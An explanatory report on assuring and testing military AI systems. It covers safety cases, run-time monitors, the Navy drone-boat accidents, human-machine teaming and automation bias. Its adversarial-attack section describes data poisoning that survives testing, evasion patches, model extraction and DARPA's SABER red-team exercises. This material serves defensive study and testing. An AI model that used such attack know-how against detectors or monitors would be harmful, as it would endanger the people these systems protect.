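In AMLAS, Hawkins and colleagues tell engineers to consider human oversight and automation bias when they allocate safety requirements to a component. The component's safety case assumes that this allocation was correct, and the argument for it belongs in the safety case for the whole system. A team could therefore complete all the paperwork for a detector with the wrong requirement. The paperwork is extensive, and *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies AMLAS to a pedestrian detector for emergency braking, counts 34 pieces of safety evidence from the process. AMLAS also doesn't develop the argument that the test platform represents the operational one.

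A companion method, *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), addresses the system level in eight stages. According to the University of York's *New system-level guidance on assuring the safety of autonomous systems published*, it extends the safety argument to the environment and the interactions between everyone and everything in it. For the drone, that would include the officer, the strike aircraft and the traffic at the crossroads. The claim about officers belongs in a SACE safety case, but testers still have to find the evidence for it.

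### Monitors, fallback modes and human shut-off

Adler and Klaes (2022) explain in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* why a model usually isn't reliable enough to support a safety claim by itself. The strictest level in civilian safety standards allows a safety function to fail between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000 demands. Adler and Klaes estimate that typical image and data classifiers err between once in 10 and once in 1,000 uses. Even the best of these would err at least ten times too often, so designers add other safeguards.

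In the wingman test that Hobbs and colleagues analysed, the run-time monitor was to prevent collisions and keep the aircraft inside a boundary. Suppose the aircraft must stay 150 metres apart. Stepping in at 150 metres would be too late, because the wingman needs room to slow down. With separation *d*, closing speed *v* and maximum braking *a*, the safety margin is

h = d − 150 − v² / (2a)

At a closing speed of 20 metres per second and braking of 2 metres per second squared, the wingman needs 100 metres to stop closing. The margin reaches zero at 250 metres, and the monitor has to act by then. The design that Hobbs and colleagues studied is a filter, which finds the command closest to the network's own that still keeps the margin from falling below zero:

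u = argmin ‖u_desired − u‖², subject to dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0

Here *u* is the command sent to the aircraft, and *α* is an increasing function that equals zero when *h* does. The constraint is loose far from the limit, where it leaves the network's commands unchanged, but at the limit it prevents the margin from shrinking further. Other monitors switch to a prepared manoeuvre instead, as the X-62A's safety limits do when they restore ordinary F-16 handling.

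Engineers can prove mathematically that the aircraft will never cross the limit, whatever the network commands, provided that the position data are right, the aircraft brakes as the model predicts and a safe command is always available. They must also be able to write the limit as a formula. They can do this for separation, altitude and boundaries, but not for telling a launcher from a lorry. A monitor can reject old positions, compare images with the training data or shut the detector off after dark. These checks reduce errors but don't guarantee that a label is correct.

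A fallback mode is what the system does when something goes wrong, such as stopping, flying home or handing control to a person. The designers can guarantee that the mode starts under stated conditions, but not that it is safe in every situation. Adler and Klaes point out that a shutdown can be dangerous at the wrong moment. A drone that flies home when it loses its link may cross the path of friendly artillery fire.

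Protective logic can also act on a wrong assessment of the situation. Leveson and Thomas describe a Tupolev airliner that landed in Moscow in 2012. Its software blocked reverse thrust until switches detected weight on the wheels, a sensible protection against reversing the engines in flight. The aircraft touched down so softly in a crosswind that the switches did not activate. Expecting reverse thrust, the pilots increased engine power to stop sooner, which drove the aircraft forward into an embankment.

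A person with a shut-off control can notice dangers that no designer listed. But the person must see the problem, understand it and act in time, and the command must then reach a part of the machine that still responds. The safety pilot in the wingman test would sit in the aircraft and could take control directly. An officer supervising a drone through a jammed link may have a stop button that does nothing. Even if the link is good, a boat at 30 knots travels about 75 metres during a five-second delay.

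### The Navy's drone-boat accidents

Two accidents in US Navy tests in 2025 show how much a system's safety depends on the connections between its parts. In August, Jeans reported for Reuters that an autonomous boat had stalled during a July test off California. While officials tried to fix a software fault, another autonomous boat hit the stalled boat's starboard side, vaulted over the deck and landed back in the water. Rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies, had built the boats. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes footage of a grey boat adrift and a black one approaching at high speed.

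Weeks earlier, a support boat had been towing a BlackSea vessel when the vessel suddenly accelerated. The support boat capsized and threw its captain into the water. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention.

There is little public evidence about the causes. One anonymous person with direct knowledge told Jeans that both accidents came from software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. The Navy and both boatbuilders declined to comment. Two other people said the Defense Innovation Unit later paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied autonomy software for some of the vessels. The pause doesn't establish that L3Harris's software caused either accident, and the company defended its product's safety.

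If the anonymous account is right, these were failures of integration and control. In the towing accident, the unsafe control action was applying power, which is normal for a free boat but dangerous for one under tow. An STPA team would want to know which software had authority over the throttle and whether it could detect the tow. Under the military standard's order of preference, a switch that physically disconnects the engine during towing would rank above an instruction to the crew.

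The collision involved a missing command, because the moving boat did not turn away or stop in time. Its own sensors, a message from the stalled boat or a human operator might have prompted that command, and Jeans does not report which of these failed. Stopping did not make the stalled boat safe either, because it became an obstacle. Testing either boat alone would not have reproduced the situation.

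Successful demonstrations had not ruled out such accidents. In April 2025, the Navy's procurement office had announced a successful demonstration of the software that controlled BlackSea's boats, calling it "a major step forward".

### Can an assurance case be trusted?

Whoever writes an assurance case usually wants the system approved. Hawkins and colleagues adopt a common definition under which a safety case should be "compelling, comprehensible and valid", but a case can be compelling without being valid. In the drone example, a contractor could report no false launchers in 10,000 images without mentioning that only 40 of those images contained a lorry. Even an honest team may collect evidence for its claim and stop once it has enough.

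*How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists this confirmation bias among four published criticisms. The others are that people writing a safety case get little guidance on building good arguments, that the method depends on a strong regulatory culture, and that it represents uncertainty poorly. The problem with uncertainty applies to the drone's safety case. If the team is 95% confident in the detector's figure and 95% confident in the officers' figure, its confidence that both hold may be as low as 90%, and a diagram of claims would not show this.

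Adler and Klaes defend assurance cases by comparing them with the usual alternative, standards that prescribe techniques. A programme that follows such a standard still relies on an argument that the techniques make the system safe, but the argument stays implicit and may rest on assumptions that don't hold for AI. An assurance case states the argument explicitly, so an auditor can challenge it. This is a good defence if the auditor is independent and has enough time and data. AMLAS supplies reusable patterns of argument and requires people outside the development team to verify the model. A programme could go further and pay a separate team to write the case against fielding the system.

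It is harder to show that a commercial model is safe, because the vendor may withhold records that AMLAS calls for. These records cover how developers chose the data, trained the model and kept the test data separate, and testing can't recreate them.

Adler and Klaes propose a modular response in which each supplier provides its own assurance case, stating what the component guarantees and under what assumptions, so that the manufacturer can check whether the parts fit together. This works if the supplier is willing to make guarantees. If it isn't, the military standard still applies, because its definition of software includes commercial products. Any missing analysis is then recorded as a risk that an official has to accept. Recording the risk is more honest than pretending the evidence exists, but it doesn't make the model safer.

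Designers can also make the system's safety depend less on the model. Hawkins and colleagues note that redundancy from components without machine learning may reduce what has to be proved about the learned component. An opaque commercial model could steer a boat inside a boundary that a simple, well-tested monitor enforces. This approach suits finding launchers less well, because no simple monitor can tell a launcher from a lorry. The force would need another sensor that fails on different vehicles from the first, more time for officers to check, or a use in which a wrong label leads only to a second look.

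## How is the system tested against an enemy who tries to deceive it?

The reliability calculations treated snow and dusk as conditions that the drone meets at some natural rate, but an enemy can choose when to move. In the invented results used there, the drone succeeded on about 77% of passes over the expected mix of desert, farmland and snow. If the enemy moves its launchers only in snow, the rate is 60%, whatever the weather is usually like. With success rate *pᵢ* in condition *i* and expected share of missions *wᵢ*, the two figures are

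- expected mix: w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃
- enemy's choice: min(p₁, p₂, p₃)

A real enemy can't always wait for snow, so the rate would probably be between 60% and 77% if the enemy had no other way to deceive the system.

The enemy can also create conditions that ordinary testing would almost never include. Suppose one paint pattern in a million makes the detector miss a launcher. A test of 299 passes, each with a randomly chosen pattern, has a 0.03% chance of including it, so the drone could easily pass its test for 99% reliability. An enemy who finds the pattern will paint it on every launcher. Enemies also learn from their attempts. If a trick fails nine times and works on the tenth, they will use it again on the eleventh, and the drone's record of nine successes in ten is a poor predictor of how it will do then.

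A model's success rate in nominal conditions is a ceiling on what a force should expect against a competent opponent, because the enemy can always do nothing. *White paper* (2026), which examines how civilian research could transfer to defence, therefore slightly overstates the case when it says that validating a model only in nominal conditions provides no evidence of how it behaves once an adversary is active.

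Testers therefore have to search for failures, as they do for a detector's worst cases, instead of sampling conditions at random. Search-based testing automates this in simulation. *White paper* considers the method directly transferable to defence and expects it to find failures caused by degraded GPS or manipulated images far more cheaply than field trials. Jamming, spoofing (feeding a receiver false signals) and blocked sensors are yet to be covered.

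Testing several tricks and reporting only the worst result exaggerates that trick's effect, because some scores will be low by chance. Suppose a drone succeeds on 80% of passes, and ten tricks, each tested over 20 passes, have no effect on it. The lowest of the ten scores will still typically be about 66%. The testers should repeat the most damaging trick on fresh passes before they report its effect.

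### Kinds of attack

The Department of Defense manual on operational testing requires live-fire tests of AI-enabled systems to include data poisoning, evasion, interrogation and extraction, along with "counter-AI techniques", a term it doesn't define. The table adds three older methods that also work against people and ordinary sensors.

| Attack | What the enemy does | Possible effect on the drone |
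|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Tampers with data for training, validation or testing | The detector learns to overlook one kind of launcher |
| Evasion | Manipulates what the system senses so that it gives a wrong answer | The detector misses a launcher in plain view |
| Interrogation | Queries the model and studies its answers | The enemy learns where the detector is weak |
| Extraction | Obtains the model's parameters or facts about its training data | The enemy can rehearse on a copy |
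| Camouflage | Makes a real target hard to see | Neither the detector nor the officer notices the launcher |
| Decoys | Sets out false targets | The officer sends aircraft to dummies |
| Jamming | Interferes with a sensor or data link | The detection never reaches the officer |

The manual defines extraction as retrieving information "from data using AI techniques", which would cover ordinary data analysis. The row in the table instead follows DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), a call for research proposals describing attacks that extract information about a model and its training data.

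Interrogation and extraction do no damage by themselves, so testers who count only missed launchers would overlook them. Testers also need to measure how much the stolen information improves a later attack.

Poisoning is particularly hard to test for because a poisoned model can still pass. DARPA gives the example of tampered training data that weakens a model in one environment while it still performs well on test ranges. An independent test dataset would reveal the weakness only if it included that environment, so testers also need to know where the training data came from and who could have altered it. *AI Integrity* (2026), which proposes government red-team exercises at leading AI companies, acknowledges uncertainty about how to test for poisoning in the huge datasets used to pre-train their models. A small detector is easier to test, since testers can poison a copy of its training data,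 retrain the detector on it and see whether the normal checks catch the change.

### From a fooled model to a failed mission

Researchers have fooled many models in laboratories, usually with precise control over the input and full access to the model. DARPA treats such results as an upper bound on what an enemy could achieve and considers it an open question whether attacks reach it in practice. A printed pattern in a field has to work despite glare, weather and a moving camera. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) explains that aerial detectors are harder to attack than ground-level ones because distance, scale and viewpoint vary more. There is even less evidence on physical attacks against models that use synthetic aperture radar, which builds images from radar echoes. *SAIPAS* (2025) reported that nobody had physically demonstrated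 an attack on target recognition in such images, and it tested its own attack only in simulation.

*Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) describes a small road test in which researchers filmed a pedestrian from a vehicle moving at about 7 kilometres an hour, using the same vehicle, camera and person throughout. The detector recognised the person with confidence above 0.9 when they held a blank sheet of paper, but failed completely when they wore a patch printed on a sheet of A4. This makes it likely that the pattern rather than the paper caused the failure, although the researchers acknowledged that they couldn't strictly control all the outdoor conditions.

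This result is for a detector at short range and doesn't carry over directly to the drone. In the earlier example, a launcher was 40 pixels long in a full-size frame. If it is 12 metres long, each pixel covers 30 centimetres, so a sheet of A4 on its roof would fill about one pixel. An enemy would need a far larger pattern that still worked from the drone's height and angle.

*FlyTrap* (2025) tested whole aircraft, using three consumer drones that follow a person by camera. The researchers flew each one ten times, without access to its internal software, to see whether a patterned umbrella would draw it closer. In one recorded sequence, a drone 5.3 metres up was descending at 2.5 metres per second and moving towards the attacker at 5 metres per second. At that rate, it would reach the ground in about two seconds, leaving an operator very little time to react. The researchers also demonstrated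 a net capture and a crash. Two of the three drones normally follow closely enough to be captured anyway, so only tests of the third could show that the umbrella had brought a drone within reach.

In this experiment, the attack did more harm than a wrong label would suggest, because the flight controls acted on the false visual cue. A military drone 2,000 metres up would not be vulnerable in the same way, and a monitor that used a separate range sensor to enforce a minimum distance might have stopped the approach. The experiment is a good reason to record what the aircraft does as well as what the detector reports, but testers can't use it to estimate how often a fielded system would fail.

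An attack's success can also depend on the software that processes the detector's output. Suppose a pattern hides the launcher in 95% of the 300 frames in a ten-second pass, and the misses are independent. If one detection is enough to raise an alert, the launcher is almost certain to appear on the officer's map. If the software requires three detections in a row to reduce false alarms, the chance falls to about 3.5%. Misses in neighbouring frames are rarely independent, so testers have to run the real video through the real software. Attackers can also target this software. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* describes earlier work on printed patches that disrupt both detecting an object and matching it from one frame to the next.

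A second sensor helps against some attacks but not others. If either the camera or a thermal sensor can raise an alert, the enemy has to fool both to hide a launcher but only one to plant a false one. Requiring both sensors to agree reverses this. The officer may spot a dummy that fools both sensors, but checking fifty dummies at a minute each would give a real launcher most of an hour to leave.

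Separate safety and security reviews can miss these interactions. In an example from Kapusta and colleagues, neither a robot's security team nor its safety board asks whether a manipulated image could make the robot move dangerously.

### How a red team works

A red team is a group of experts who play the enemy. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Nathaniel Bastian, who manages DARPA's SABER programme, said that work on AI security had been "overly focused on the model", when an enemy could also attack the surroundings, the sensors, the data links or the training data. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) makes a similar criticism of red teams for generative AI, which tend to look for flaws in single models and overlook how models, users and their environment interact.

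The team begins with a threat model, a description of the enemy it will play. For the drone, the enemy might be a brigade that wants to move its launchers unseen. It has paint, nets, dummies and jammers, a week to prepare, and one crashed drone to study. The team needs the threat model to interpret the results. For example, an attack that requires the detector's parameters is alarming if the enemy can recover them from the wreck, but much less so if the drone erases them when it crashes.

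The organisers then decide how much access to give the team. White-box access lets the team examine the model's internals, grey-box access gives it partial knowledge, and black-box access lets it only submit inputs and see outputs. DARPA also lists hidden-box access, which apparently means the team can't query the model at all. *AI Integrity* recommends starting with full access, knowledge of the defences and plenty of time, then removing these advantages in later rounds. Testing in this order finds the worst weaknesses early and shows how far the defence depends on secrecy. If an attack works only with white-box access, protecting the parameters may be cheaper than retraining the detector.

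An attack's success should be judged by its effect on the mission. Suppose an attack halves the detector's recall per frame. The unit finds 32 launchers in 40 passes without the attack and 28 in 40 passes with it. The mission success rate falls from 80% to 70%, a much smaller drop than the one in recall. With so few passes, the 95% interval for the difference runs from a loss of about 29 percentage points to a gain of 9, so the attack may have done nothing or been quite damaging. Mixing the two kinds of pass on the same days keeps a change in the weather from being mistaken for an effect of the attack.

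The team's report should cover failed attacks as well as successful ones, and the access, time and money that each required. Failed attacks offer some reassurance, but if ten people fail in a week, an enemy with a year might still succeed. Nor can the team's failures be converted into a reliability figure, because its attacks are not a random sample of the enemy's future ones. If the developers then train the detector on the red team's patterns, the next test needs new patterns, for the same reason that testers withhold the independent test dataset.

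### DARPA's SABER programme

DARPA's SABER programme attempts this kind of testing on near-term military systems. Its public page, *SABER*, describes the operational security risks of AI-enabled battlefield systems as "largely unknown" because nobody has demonstrated the laboratory attacks in operational settings. In a DARPA announcement, Bastian expresses particular concern that an adversary could combine several kinds of attack.

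The 24-month plan has two exercises, each with four experiments that last a week apiece and are spread over nine months. In the first exercise, the red team tries to slow an autonomous ground vehicle on its way to a destination. In the second, it tries to reduce the share of missions, such as reconnaissance or strike, that rotary-wing drones complete. The first experiment in each exercise uses only existing tools, to provide a baseline. The red team may combine printed objects, cyberattacks, electronic warfare and attacks designed with AI.

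The call for proposals ruled out giving the team passwords, planted back doors or model parameters in advance. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), published later that month, added that the exercises would compare all four levels of access. The team must also deal with several sensors at once, and its score depends partly on how much it degrades a human supervisor's decisions.

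DARPA measures the red team with a formula:

ARTE = 1 / (θ_P × P + θ_T × T + θ_C × C)

*P* is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without one. *T* and *C* are the time and cost of the attack, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the *θ* terms are weights that DARPA can change between exercises. With invented weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, an attack that halves performance (*P* = 0.5) with time and cost of 0.5 each scores 1 / 0.5, or 2. An attack that cuts performance to a quarter at the maximum time and cost scores only 1 / 0.55, or about 1.8.

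The formula sensibly rewards attacks within an enemy's means, but it measures the red team's progress rather than the vehicle's safety. DARPA wants the score to rise 40% above the baseline by the last experiment of each exercise. In the example, the team could raise its score from 2 to 2.8 by cutting time and cost from 0.5 to about 0.14 each, without slowing the vehicle any further. A commander deciding whether to use the vehicle would need *P* and the actual speeds.

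SABER also leaves out attacks that a real enemy would try. The team may not take over the steering without going through the AI, or launch cyberattacks on command posts. That keeps the research focused on AI, but a vehicle that does well in these tests could still be easy to stop by other means. The programme also excludes generative models, which have weaknesses of their own, such as following instructions hidden in text. DARPA will give the defenders feedback, but making their systems more robust is outside the programme.

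The latest public news is of two contracts. SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026) records an award of about $3.9 million to BAE Systems on 1 February 2026. In May, Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. If the programme's schedule started with the BAE award, the ground-vehicle exercise runs from June 2026 to February 2027 and the drone exercise from March to November 2027.

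DARPA does not appear to have published any exercise results as of early December 2026, and the public may never see many of them. Participants need at least a Secret clearance, and DARPA must approve any publication.

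## How are the operators measured as part of the system?

The weakest claim in the drone's safety case was that officers would reject at least 99 of every 100 false launchers. Testers can't settle such a claim by measuring the detector and the officer separately. Suppose the detector is right about 90% of pictures and an officer working alone is right about 85%. Together they might reach 97% if the officer caught most of the detector's mistakes. They would stay at 90% if the officer accepted everything, and could fall below 85% if the officer overruled the detector mainly when it was right. The separate scores are compatible with all of these results, so testers need to test the human-machine team, meaning the operators and the AI-enabled system as one unit.

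### What US testers have to assess

The Department of Defense manual on operational testing requires each programme's test strategy to include a plan for evaluating human-machine teaming. Among the things testers must assess are:

- **Usability:** how easily people can work with the system and its displays.
- **Task performance:** how often the system does its job correctly, how often it does something unintended, how quickly it responds and how much work it can handle.
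- **Predictability:** how well users can predict and interpret what the system does, including when it leaves the conditions it was built for.
- **Confidence:** whether users have confidence in the system and can interpret its decisions.
- **Correction:** whether users recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time to protect the mission.

Predictability is easy to overlook but fairly easy to test. Before each pass, testers could tell the officer the light, the height and the kind of camouflage, ask whether the detector will find the launcher, and compare the answers with what happens. An officer who doesn't know that the detector fails on netted launchers at dusk will assume from an empty map that the valley is empty, and won't know to send a second drone.

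The manual uses "workload" for the amount of work the system can handle. A contractor could satisfy the workload line by reporting that the software processes 500 detections an hour, without checking whether any officer could keep up. A different passage covers the strain on the operator and calls for "quantitative cognitive and physiological assessments". The list has no pass marks, so each programme has to decide how much strain or how many uncorrected errors it will tolerate.

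### Time, workload and awareness

The most direct measures are whether the team's decision was right and how long it took. To judge whether it was right, testers need to know the true position of every launcher. To time it, they need to agree on when the clock starts. Timing from when the symbol appears on the map measures only the officer. Commanders usually care about the whole system, which is timed from when the launcher comes into view. Accuracy and speed should be assessed together, because an officer who accepts every symbol after two seconds will be fast but will also accept the incorrect ones.

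An officer can also get good results while close to overload. The usual questionnaire for measuring workload is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Hart and Staveland published in 1988. After a session, the operator rates six kinds of load on scales from 0 to 100. In the full version, the operator also picks the scale in each of the 15 possible pairs that contributed more to the load. A scale's weight is the number of times the operator picked it. The ratings below are invented.

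| Scale | Rating | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 4 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 |
| Time pressure | 90 | 5 |
| Performance (0 is perfect, 100 is failure) | 40 | 2 |
| Effort | 70 | 3 |
| Frustration | 60 | 1 |

The weighted score is the sum of each rating times its weight, divided by 15, which gives about 75. Many researchers skip the weights and take the plain average, which here is 58. A programme that used the weighted score in the spring and the plain average in the autumn could therefore report a large fall in workload when nothing had changed. Neither score has a natural threshold for danger, so the index is better for comparing two displays than for declaring one safe. It also depends on the operators' memory and honesty, so some testers add physical measurements such as heart rate, as DARPA's researchers did with their L-29 pilots.

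Situation awareness is the operator's grasp of what is going on. Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), also from 1988, measures it by stopping a simulation at unannounced moments, blanking the screens and asking questions. An officer might have to say where the launchers are, which reports are too old to act on, and which launcher will reach the woods first. These questions cover perception, understanding and prediction, and testers score the answers against the simulator's record.

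The technique can reveal a danger that decision scores miss. If the software has handled everything well for an hour, the officer may have made no errors and yet be unable to place a single launcher on a blank map. That officer is not ready to take over when the software fails. The drawbacks are that nobody can freeze a live flight, and that the interruptions may prompt officers to pay more attention than usual.

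### Stated trust and actual reliance

Testers often ask operators how much they trust a system. A common questionnaire, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000, asks operators to rate 12 statements from 1 to 7. The answers describe the operator's attitude, which Pomales and Charnetzki (2025), in *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems*, distinguish from trustworthiness, a property of the system. Reliance is different from both. It is what the operator does with the system's output, and testers have to observe it.

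Officers' reliance on a detector doesn't always match their trust in it. An officer who distrusts the detector but has forty detections waiting may accept them all because checking would take too long. Another may think highly of the detector but still check every picture because orders require it. Reliance also depends on how confident officers are in their own eyesight. People sometimes rely on a system less than they should. The War Zone describes a DARPA trial in which a fighter pilot switched off an AI assistant before it could help because he was convinced it would endanger him.

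Testers measure operators' reliance on the software by recording separately how they respond to correct and incorrect advice. In an invented example, the software labels 200 pictures "launcher" or "no launcher", and the operator accepts or rejects each label.

| | Officer accepts | Officer rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct advice | 171 | 9 | 180 |
| Incorrect advice | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Total | 185 | 15 | 200 |

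The team's final answer was right 177 times (88.5%), slightly less often than the software alone (90%), because the officer rejected more correct labels (nine) than incorrect ones (six). The officer also accepted 70% of the incorrect labels. Judged only by the officer's 92.5% approval rate, the team would have seemed to work well.

A second officer might accept 179 of the correct labels and only six of the incorrect ones. The approval rate is again 92.5%, but this team is right 193 times, or 96.5%. An officer who approves 185 of the 200 labels could be accepting anywhere from five to 20 errors. A high approval rate shows that officers are using the software, unlike the analysts in Somalia who gave up on Maven. It doesn't show that they are checking the labels, because a careless officer will approve nearly everything, and so will a careful officer if the software is good.

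Reliance is calibrated when the operator accepts most of the correct advice and little of the wrong advice. Even the full table measures this imprecisely, because good software makes few errors. Fourteen acceptances out of 20 are compatible with a true rate from 48% to 85%. Testers should also split the bottom row by type of error, since accepting a false "launcher" may kill a lorry's crew, while accepting a false "no launcher" lets a launcher escape.

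An officer who accepts the AI's label when it wrongly marks an object as a launcher might have made the same mistake alone, so agreement doesn't prove that the AI influenced the officer. Testers can ask for the officer's own answer before showing the label, but that may make officers defend their first answer, and in service the label would already be on the screen. Testers can instead show the same pictures without labels to a similar group of officers.

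### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) reports the largest military-themed experiment on it, a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own forces or an adversary's.

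After five practice rounds with feedback, each person did ten rounds with partly or fully hidden features and a time limit of ten or seven seconds. They answered, usually received advice, and could then change their answer. The advice came from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and the source was described as either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing. The experimenters decided at random whether the advice was correct.

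People switched in 23% of the rounds with advice. For AI advice, the estimated probability of switching was 20% among people with the least background in AI, 25% among those with some and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as overconfidence among people who know a little. People who got every practice round wrong switched after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got them all right. Among people with below-average trust in AI, the description of how much the algorithm had been tested made little difference.

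Switching isn't the same as automation bias, though, because a person who switches from a wrong answer to a right one has used the advice well. The participants also had good reason to want help, since they averaged 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, barely better than guessing. The experiment helps show who follows a machine's advice, but its results can't be used to predict how often a trained officer would accept errors from a detector that is usually right.

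For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin ran the same experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. The analysis covered the easier rounds, which participants could have solved themselves.

| Measure | Cadets | Public |
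|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of all AI rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of rounds with wrong advice (modelled) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Average score for trust in AI (0 to 1) | 0.61 | 0.59 |

The cadets followed wrong advice about half as often, although their stated trust was almost the same, so a trust questionnaire alone would have missed the difference. Trust scores also did not predict which individuals would follow wrong advice.

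The third row probably still understates the problem. With only two possible answers, wrong advice can mislead only someone whose first answer was right. If first answers were about as accurate as in practice, wrong advice changed roughly 11% of the cadets' right answers and 35% of the public's. The same difficulty affects the finding that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, which Kahn and colleagues call algorithm aversion. Judging by the number of rounds, this figure appears to include people who had already given the right answer and had no reason to switch, so it is poor evidence of distrust.

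Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the cadets' better results, but they acknowledge that they can't prove it. The cadets were also better at recognising the aircraft, knew more about AI, volunteered for course credit and took the survey three years after the public did. The gap remained after a statistical adjustment for practice scores and AI background, but a trial that randomly assigned cadets to receive the training would be much stronger evidence. Cadets answering a 12-minute survey were also under little of the pressure that an officer faces on duty.

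Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies. Improving the detector may therefore make officers worse at catching the errors that remain. The finding also means that officers will stay alert in a test with an error in every third picture, so they will perform better there than in service.

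### Do people and AI do better together?

The broadest evidence comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 106 experiments that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23. Combinations tended to gain when people were better than the AI at the task and to lose when the AI was better, presumably because people who were better at the task could tell when to overrule the AI.

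Most of these experiments were civilian, and an average over such varied tasks is weak evidence about any one headquarters. Still, they show that a programme can make its results look better by comparing officers who use the software only with officers working alone. That test is much easier to pass than one that also requires them to beat the software alone. A force may have legal or moral reasons to keep the officer even if the software scores higher by itself, but it should then know how much performance it is giving up.

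The US Air Force has mostly published the easier comparison. Its Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) are two-week experiments in Las Vegas in which companies write planning software alongside the crews who test it. In DASH 1, in April 2025, the software suggested actions a crew could take toward something on the battlefield, from attack to rescue. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) reports that crews first worked through a scenario with their usual tools, then through a similar one with the new software. With the software, average decision time fell to one-seventh of what it had been. The software also responded to more than twice as many problems as people alone and produced three times as many valid solutions, with errors "on par with human error".

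A seven-fold gain is probably too large to come from practice alone. But every crew did the unaided run first, so the gain combines the effect of the software with the effect of practice. If half the crews had started with the software, the Air Force could have separated the two.

Accounts of DASH 2, the exercise in matching weapons to targets, differ on how many options the software produced. The War Zone quotes a general who took part as saying that the machine produced ten courses of action in eight seconds, while the humans produced three in 16 minutes. The official figure was 30 times as many options, so the two figures are evidently based on different counts. The general also said some options were not viable, such as using a weapon with an infrared sensor in cloudy weather. Researchers collected data on the operators' workload and teamwork, but the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments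 With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* gives no figures for either.

In DASH 3 in September 2025, the software drew up whole courses of action. The best tool's plans were 97% viable, compared with the 48% for people mentioned earlier (Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*). Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) gives several reasons for caution. The organisers deliberately chose problems outside the operators' normal training, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship. Operators worked with unclassified stand-ins for their usual networks and data. The company behind the best tool had reformatted all the briefing material for its software, but nobody reformatted it for the people. Comparing the best of several tools with an overall human figure also favours the software.

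A more basic problem is that neither percentage measures how well the operators and the software perform together. If the software alone is at 97% and people alone are at 48%, the pooled experiments suggest that adding people would tend to lower performance. But judging a plan may be much easier than writing one, so the operators could still have caught the last 3%. To find out, the Air Force would have to report how many bad plans the operators approved and how many good ones they rejected. One lieutenant said that seeing roughly "80% solutions" had increased her trust, which is a reasonable reaction to a useful first draft but doesn't show whether she would spot the missing 20%.

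The Air Force then combined three kinds of tool in one workflow in a May 2026 experiment called MASH. A captain reported that one task had taken his team 50 minutes to an hour a week earlier and that they could now do five or six in that time, though they had also had a week's practice (Henley 2026, *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*). DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* quotes the colonel in charge as saying data analysis was still under way.

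Another DASH, in July 2026, again compared baseline runs with software-assisted ones, according to Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*. The U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* shows specialists analysing operator workload at the event. Neither account gives results. The series therefore provides decent evidence that the software saves time in simulated planning, but almost none about calibrated reliance.

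### Patriot and Aegis

The best-known failures of a military human-machine team involved the Patriot, a US Army missile system that shoots down aircraft and incoming missiles. On 23 March 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war, a Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado jet returning to base, killing both crew members.

A British board of inquiry found that the Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the display showed it coming straight at the battery. The classification rules covered missiles worldwide and were much broader than the threat from Iraq required. The crew sent an electronic query to identify the aircraft and got no reply, probably because the Tornado's identification equipment had lost power. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, simpler identification mode. Much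 of its communications equipment was still in transit, so the crew lacked the wider picture of air traffic. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and did so. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

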